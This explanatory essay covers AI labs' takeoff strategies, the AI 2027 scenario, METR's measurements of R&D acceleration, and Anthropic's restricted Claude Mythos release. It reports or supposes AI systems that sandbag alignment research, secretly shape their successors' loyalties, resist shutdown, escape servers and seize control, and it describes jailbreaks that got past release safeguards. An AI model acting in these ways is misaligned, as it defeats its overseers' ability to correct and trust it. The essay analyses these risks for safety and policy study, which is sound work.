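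The company pauses at the third step because its AI can then do the most safety work without being far more dangerous than before. If it can't control its systems until then, it should stop earlier. It should also slow down earlier if its security is poor and its rivals depend on models and methods stolen from it, because they would slow down too and it would lose almost none of its lead.

The company must keep part of its lead for the AI that takes over from its developers, because even after a successful handover that AI will have less careful rivals and will need time to make its successors safe. If it finds a way to align stronger systems that takes little extra effort, it can give the method to everyone. If the method takes a lot of extra effort, rivals may refuse to use it. The AI would then have to outrun them, get governments to restrain them or sabotage them, which is much the same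 choice its developers faced.

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider giving up the race, as Clymer does. They think it quite plausible that this will seem obviously right in hindsight. But they expect chief executives to resist it, and a company that gives up has to hope that the new leader will use its safety methods properly. Another option is to create digital copies of human brains that can work at the speed of AI. They guess this would take three to five years even with vast resources, so a company with only a few months would have almost no hope of doing it.

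Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of their own plan. Lifland estimated the odds for three versions of what the United States might do, assuming that it starts in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from when AI can automate coding to when it could take over the world.

| Course | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
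|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Plan D) | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| Burn the lead (Plan C) | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Burn the lead with domestic regulation (Plan C+) | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |

On these figures, using the lead for safety research lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how the company uses its time and resources, rather than from the extra time. Domestic regulation adds nearly five months but only another five points. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, so these differences could easily be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland also differ widely about the best case. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of takeover under strong international cooperation, while Lifland's estimate for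 the slowdown they both recommend implies 28%.

Plan C also needs many things to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes the same criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, listing eight conditions that must all hold. If each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. A company spending its lead needs to stay ahead, keep its weights secure, detect scheming, recognise when to pause and have an AI that is good at safety research. Clymer's plan is less fragile in one respect, because Magma can choose a coordinated pause or give up the race if it can't trust its AI enough to hand over to it.

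### Can AI do the safety research?

All these plans rely on AI to do much of the safety research. AI is most likely to succeed at research where it can measure its results, because it can then try many methods and keep the ones that work. Greenblatt and Larsen think research on controlling AI is often of this kind. Developers can have a system try to get past their safeguards, see how far it gets, and then improve the safeguards.

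This research covers some of the safety work that Magma would need. But the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked because they could measure whether each failure had become less common. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a powerful system is hiding its goals. The models were also small, and a method that corrects a small model may not correct one that understands how its developers are testing it.

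Magma would also have to decide which research to pursue when there is no quick way to measure success. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that AI will be too weak at this kind of open-ended work for a safe handover. They suggest testing this by having experts judge an AI's work, or by training a model without certain ideas and seeing whether it can rediscover them.

If AI becomes good at safety research later than at other research, it may already be speeding up its own development enormously by the time it can take over the safety work. Clymer also fears that developers who suddenly had powerful AI assistants would waste much of their help, because very few people have thought deeply about how to evaluate safety.

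People could choose the projects and check the results while AI did everything else. This would be safer but would limit how much AI could speed up the research. Suppose human judgement takes up a quarter of the work and AI does the other three-quarters ten times as fast. The research would then go only about three times as fast, and Clymer's eight months would provide about two years' worth of progress instead of more than six. Even if AI did its share instantly, the research could go no more than four times as fast.

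Human judgement may limit Magma's rivals less than it limits safety research, because capabilities research usually produces a result that a computer can score, such as whether a program runs faster or a model solves more problems. A reader of Karnofsky's playbook warned that AI might speed up such work more than it speeds up alignment research or the human cooperation needed to use it well. Suppose rivals move three times as fast, and human judgement limits safety research to three times its old speed. A six-month lead would then last two months, enough time for only the same six months' worth of safety research. Magma would gain little by waiting for better AI before it paused.

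A misaligned AI might also do the research badly on purpose. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this one of the two most serious dangers before a handover, along with an AI secretly altering its successors so that they share its goals. They propose closely monitoring AIs that do research, and studying models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, in the hope that what works on these will also work on an AI that is really scheming. A human expert might spot a flawed experiment, but would have more trouble noticing that an AI had steered a whole research programme away from the most useful question.

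Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks people working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers even without sabotage. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts people would accept it. Magma could guard against this by deciding before the pause which results would rule out a handover, and by letting outsiders judge whether it had obtained them. If the research failed, Magma would have to either keep its system weak enough to control and seek a longer pause with its rivals, or give up the race.

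## Using the system in secret to speed up AI research

Magma plans to pause and use its best AI mainly for safety research. A less careful company could use the same AI to build a stronger one and tell almost nobody. Kokotajlo expects companies to do this by default. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might happen, following an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, from its first useful coding agents to superintelligence.

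### From coding agents to automated research

OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and trains its AI to be good at AI research. The scenario measures the effect with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier counts only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability.

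| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top experts at running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding in AI research better than the best human coder | 4 |
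| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 do most of the research, with some human direction | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI does every part of AI research at least as well as the best human researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | One copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies are running | 50 |

By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. The best still suggest ideas, but the AI often replies that it tested them three weeks ago and found them unpromising. By September the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. If it keeps racing, it has superintelligence in December, nine months after AI took over the coding.

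Speeding up algorithmic progress 50 times speeds up AI progress as a whole by less. The paper attributes only about half of ordinary progress to algorithms and the rest to growing computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up much. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

*AI 2027* treats its dates as uncertain. Its notes give median estimates, made in 2025, that range from 2028 to 2030 for an AI that could take over coding. They also say the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

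### The feedback loop

OpenBrain's research speeds up because each system helps to build the next.

1. The company trains an AI that can do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. It runs thousands of copies, which adds far more labour than it could hire.
3. People and copies together find better algorithms.
4. The company uses these algorithms to train a more capable model from the same computing power.
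5. The new model can do more of the research, and does it better, so the next round goes faster.

A waiting period would interrupt the loop before the fifth step.

In the scenario, OpenBrain uses a model to help train its successor. It lets the model think for a long time about a problem, use tools and consult other copies of itself, then keeps only the best answers. It trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo in a similar way. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and OpenBrain extends it to other work once its models can judge answers well enough.

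The authors used the loop to estimate how long it would take to get from an AI that does all the coding to one that does all the research. With only humans working on the software, they thought this would take about 3.5 years, or 42 months. But the multiplier would rise exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. If W is the work in months at the human pace, and the multiplier rises from a to b as the work gets done, the time needed is

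(W / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

which is 8.4 × 0.8 / 1.61, or about four months. The answer depends mostly on the two multipliers. If they were 2 and 5 instead, the same work would take nearly 14 months.

### What could stop the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers. Its algorithms improve only 50 times as fast, because it lacks the computing power to test everything the copies think of.

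Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, gives a simple model of this limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. The rate at which researchers improve algorithms is then proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

A company with a fixed supply of chips needs four times the labour to improve its algorithms twice as fast, and nine times the labour to improve them three times as fast.

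Some of the work may also resist automation, as in safety research. Thomas Kwa argues that even instant coding would at most double the output of people who spend half their time on other things. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI* describes a case where AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since progress depends on more than engineering.

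The third limit is that good ideas get harder to find, so the difficulty of improving the system, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, may rise faster than the AI's ability to do research. The loop would then slow down by itself.

The loop could also run very fast and then stop. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field where ordinary research would reach its limits after another five to ten years. If AI made research 100 times faster, it would reach them in 18 to 37 days. Such a brief explosion would still be dangerous if five to ten years of progress were enough to produce superintelligence.

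More chips would loosen the first limit, and companies buy them with revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google was growing eightfold a year in early 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. This gives a company a reason to sell access to its AI, because keeping its best system to itself would mean giving up money that could have paid for more experiments.

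### Why keep it secret?

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. It says the model is too dangerous, and its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. But the company also wants to concentrate on research. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in the US government know everything Agent-2 can do.

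A real company would be tempted to do the same, partly to extend its lead. Secrecy would keep rivals from training their models on the system's outputs, and chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, has one of 10. OpenBrain's lead in algorithms therefore grows each month by 15 months of progress at the old pace.

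Security is another reason for secrecy, because an AI that can do research is especially valuable to thieves, who can use it to speed up their own. In the scenario, stealing Agent-1 would have made Chinese research almost 50% faster. Telling fewer people reduces the number who can leak a method in conversation. But hiding a system from the public doesn't protect its weights. Spies inside OpenBrain help China steal Agent-2 in February 2027, copying it in small pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours.

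Secrecy also prevents outsiders from misusing the system. OpenBrain eventually releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, and evaluators find that a version retrained on public data can give amateurs frighteningly good instructions for making a biological weapon. But the ordinary version is very hard to trick while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. This danger is therefore mostly a reason to guard the weights, and a much weaker reason to hide the system's existence or keep out researchers whom the company could monitor.

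None of this protects anyone from the AI itself or from the people who control it. Safety researchers have long worried about AI that can do AI research, mainly because a company might use it internally to advance faster than people could follow. OpenBrain uses this ability as an excuse not to inform the public.

### What secrecy costs

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo mainly objects that too few people would check the work. Of the 250 people who know about Agent-2, only ten are on the alignment team. OpenBrain later sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was supposed to see models before deployment, sees nothing because its agreement covers only external deployment.

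The same small group would have to settle questions that have no technical answer. Kokotajlo asks whether the AI should ever lie for the greater good, and whom it should obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree. The group might also have to choose between a powerful system and a weaker one whose thoughts people could monitor. Its members would have strong motives to believe they had not already taken a terrible risk.

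He says AI developers are in a worse position than rocket engineers, who can simulate a launch using well-understood physics. Engineers still lose rockets, but they can then find the fault and try again. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training, and if the AI hides its faults, its developers may not get another attempt.

Governments would also have less time to react. When Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the British and American institutes had no way to track systems that companies used only internally. Clymer and colleagues want companies to tell their governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-assisted research creates. They also want developers to keep understanding how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does most of the work. The deadline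 they set for this is the point at which giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Most of the precautions take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited until then to start would be far too late. They cite the evaluation group Apollo Research on the loss of human oversight, and Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warned about companies using powerful AI out of public view.

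Secrecy also concentrates power, because a few people with sole access to a superhuman system are in the best position to carry out an AI-enabled coup.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that openness would help China. Kokotajlo replies that the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from Stalin, who knew more about it than Congress did. Secrecy could still be useful, since a rival that knows about a project may lack its methods. But a company can keep its methods secret while publishing what its systems can do and why it thinks they are safe.

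### OpenBrain's decision

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Its goals include continuing AI research and avoiding being shut down, so it does poor work on the alignment research most likely to expose it. It also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often, but these tools sometimes give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design something more transparent. The leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months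 behind.

In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while other staff argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

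The story then splits into two endings. If OpenBrain keeps going, its AI gains control, builds enough robots to manage without people and kills everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, the United States pools the computing power of its leading projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to systems that reason in readable text, which lets them catch misalignment and eventually build an aligned superintelligence. But that system obeys a small group of executives and officials, who then control humanity's future.

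OpenBrain's leadership may have more time than it claims. DeepCent is two months behind, but at the two companies' August speeds, it would need five months to make the progress that OpenBrain makes in two. DeepCent could catch up sooner if its own AI improved or it stole another model, but OpenBrain probably has time for a few weeks of tests.

In the story, outsiders get a say only because an employee breaks the rules by leaking information. Without the leak, the people who had already staked the company on Agent-4 would have decided its future alone. The story illustrates Kokotajlo's case for disclosure, but it isn't independent evidence because he helped write it.

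The scenario also gives OpenBrain an unusually comfortable lead over its American rivals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises this to put two of them only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. A company with such a small lead would have to investigate a suspicious system much faster, or persuade its rivals to stop too.

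### Is AI research speeding up?

The best evidence about real companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

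The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

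METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make very important contributions to the core of model training, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found nothing that seemed likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

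Doubling overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. If better algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provide two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. In her model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so this takes between four and nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The two figures agree well, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's model is very simple.

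Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. A company could therefore be well into takeoff before outsiders could tell from its released products.

Anthropic's public statements also suggested a smaller speedup than its private ones. In August it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"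 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. DeepMind may have been getting less from AI than Anthropic was. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that DeepMind's speed-up was much lower because its models were worse at coding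 and research. The two companies may also have measured different things, or DeepMind's pace may have changed during the autumn.

### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

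They calculated that AI had sped up overall progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
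| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and the last assumes that METR's estimate is right. The first three leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make the dates earlier.

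Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress is speeding up but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He is cautious mainly because past measurements are noisy, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can change a forecast substantially.

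If the pace of progress does not change again, a milestone that was three years away at the old pace would be 28 months away at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times as fast) and 12 months away at the high end (three times as fast). Mowshowitz concludes that a good plan must work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027.

Paul Christiano, who made the case for a slow takeoff in 2018, is now among the most alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano predicts progress is about to become very rapid, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

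### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that won't make its research public can still let outsiders observe it from inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had admitted METR staff on terms it compared to those of resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
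|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

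Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Outsiders with good access have already found things the companies had missed or played down. METR showed that Anthropic's public account understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

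But the public learns only part of what the evaluators see. METR began its study of Anthropic before the October announcement, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how fast takeoff might be. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

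METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that promises to use part of its lead for safety is doing so.

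Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment from the companies, and it had the right to say when redactions affected its findings. It has also criticised Anthropic before, saying in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Still, METR depends on the companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One member of the team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

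Anthropic's reason for the redactions justifies keeping research methods from competitors, but not from everyone. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could give legislators the full report. Giving a confidential version to several public bodies would let more people check METR's conclusions without helping competitors. It should not go only to the White House, because Kokotajlo fears that a President who knows the secret will help the company keep it.

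## Releasing to a chosen few: Claude Mythos in 2026

OpenBrain lets almost nobody outside the company use its best system. A developer can instead choose a limited release, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computers. Mythos fell short of human-level AI, but Anthropic faced a small version of the first developer's choice. The company had an ability that no other company had shown, and it expected many others to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

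### What Anthropic feared

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos's abilities and safety, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before giving staff an early version on 24 February, the first time it had held such a review before internal use. The review was meant to ensure that the model wouldn't damage the company's own computer systems.

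In tests, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and wrote working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some examples. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Anthropic feared that once such abilities spread, attacks on businesses and public services would become much more frequent and destructive.

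No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic says the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and it judged the risk of a catastrophe to be low. Another company with the same model could have sold it immediately.

The nearest precedent was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks that worry was reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 proved harmless. He considers the danger from Mythos much more definite, because a general release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain attacks on nearly all the world's software. He adds that Anthropic could in theory have used those attacks itself. Limited release protects people from misuse by outsiders, but they still have to trust the developer.

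### From partners to the public

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers.

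In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the best available tools, so the programme reached only a tiny fraction of them.

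Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it launched a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

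A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It now said Fable's safeguards were strong enough. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a whole class of safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic conceded that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks.

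| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, to an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | About 50 partners, to Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers, after a government order |
| 26 June | Some American organisations again, to Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public again, to Fable 5 |

The public therefore waited 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff for a model of this class, and nine weeks longer than the first partners.

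Anthropic kept separate public and restricted versions when it updated the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of access. It later released Fable 5.2 to the public, and in November it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

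The choice of partners would matter much more with human-level AI than it did with Mythos. Google was among the first to get Mythos even though it competes with Anthropic, but Anthropic limited partners' commercial advantage by allowing only security work. A human-level system could do almost any office job. A bank or software company with early access would have a huge skilled workforce that its competitors lacked, so the developer would be deciding which companies prospered.

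### The government intervenes

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreigners from using it. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June relied on its export control powers, which it normally uses to restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The order covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.

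The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check.

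Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law setting out a clear and fair procedure for doing so. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything.

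On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that by then Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government tests. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too.

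The restriction on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was milder. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. The government had never made such a request before a release. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies. It told staff that officials were approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

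OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The only general framework came from an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order directed agencies to set up a system under which companies could choose to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). But the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

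Neither intervention stopped training or most internal use. The order against Anthropic affected its foreign employees, but American staff could keep working with the models, which customers could not buy. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block internal use too.

### Did the head start help defenders?

Companies that repaired their own software gained the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

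Open-source projects fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, and that the software industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw is made public. But it admitted that Mythos was adding to the burden on already overworked maintainers.

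In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic publicity move, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's result is some evidence against the last point. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. But Schneier was right that few of the flaws had been fixed.

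The harshest review came five months later from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's findings from Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since September, while Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

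The ledger undercounts the fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's separate dashboard, which counts every reported flaw that a maintainer has patched, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The dashboard showed 629 patched flaws. It had shown 421 two months earlier, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

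| Open-source flaws | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

By the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. More than half of the reports were less than 90 days old, so many fixes may still have been in progress. But even if all the patches were for older reports, roughly three-quarters of those reports would still have been open. Anthropic was finding more than 50 possible flaws for each one patched.

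Many of the possible flaws may be unimportant or not real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives a 94% validity rate for the 6,376 candidates that outside experts had reviewed, but these were only about a sixth of the total, and the rate counts duplicates as valid. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's reviews, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

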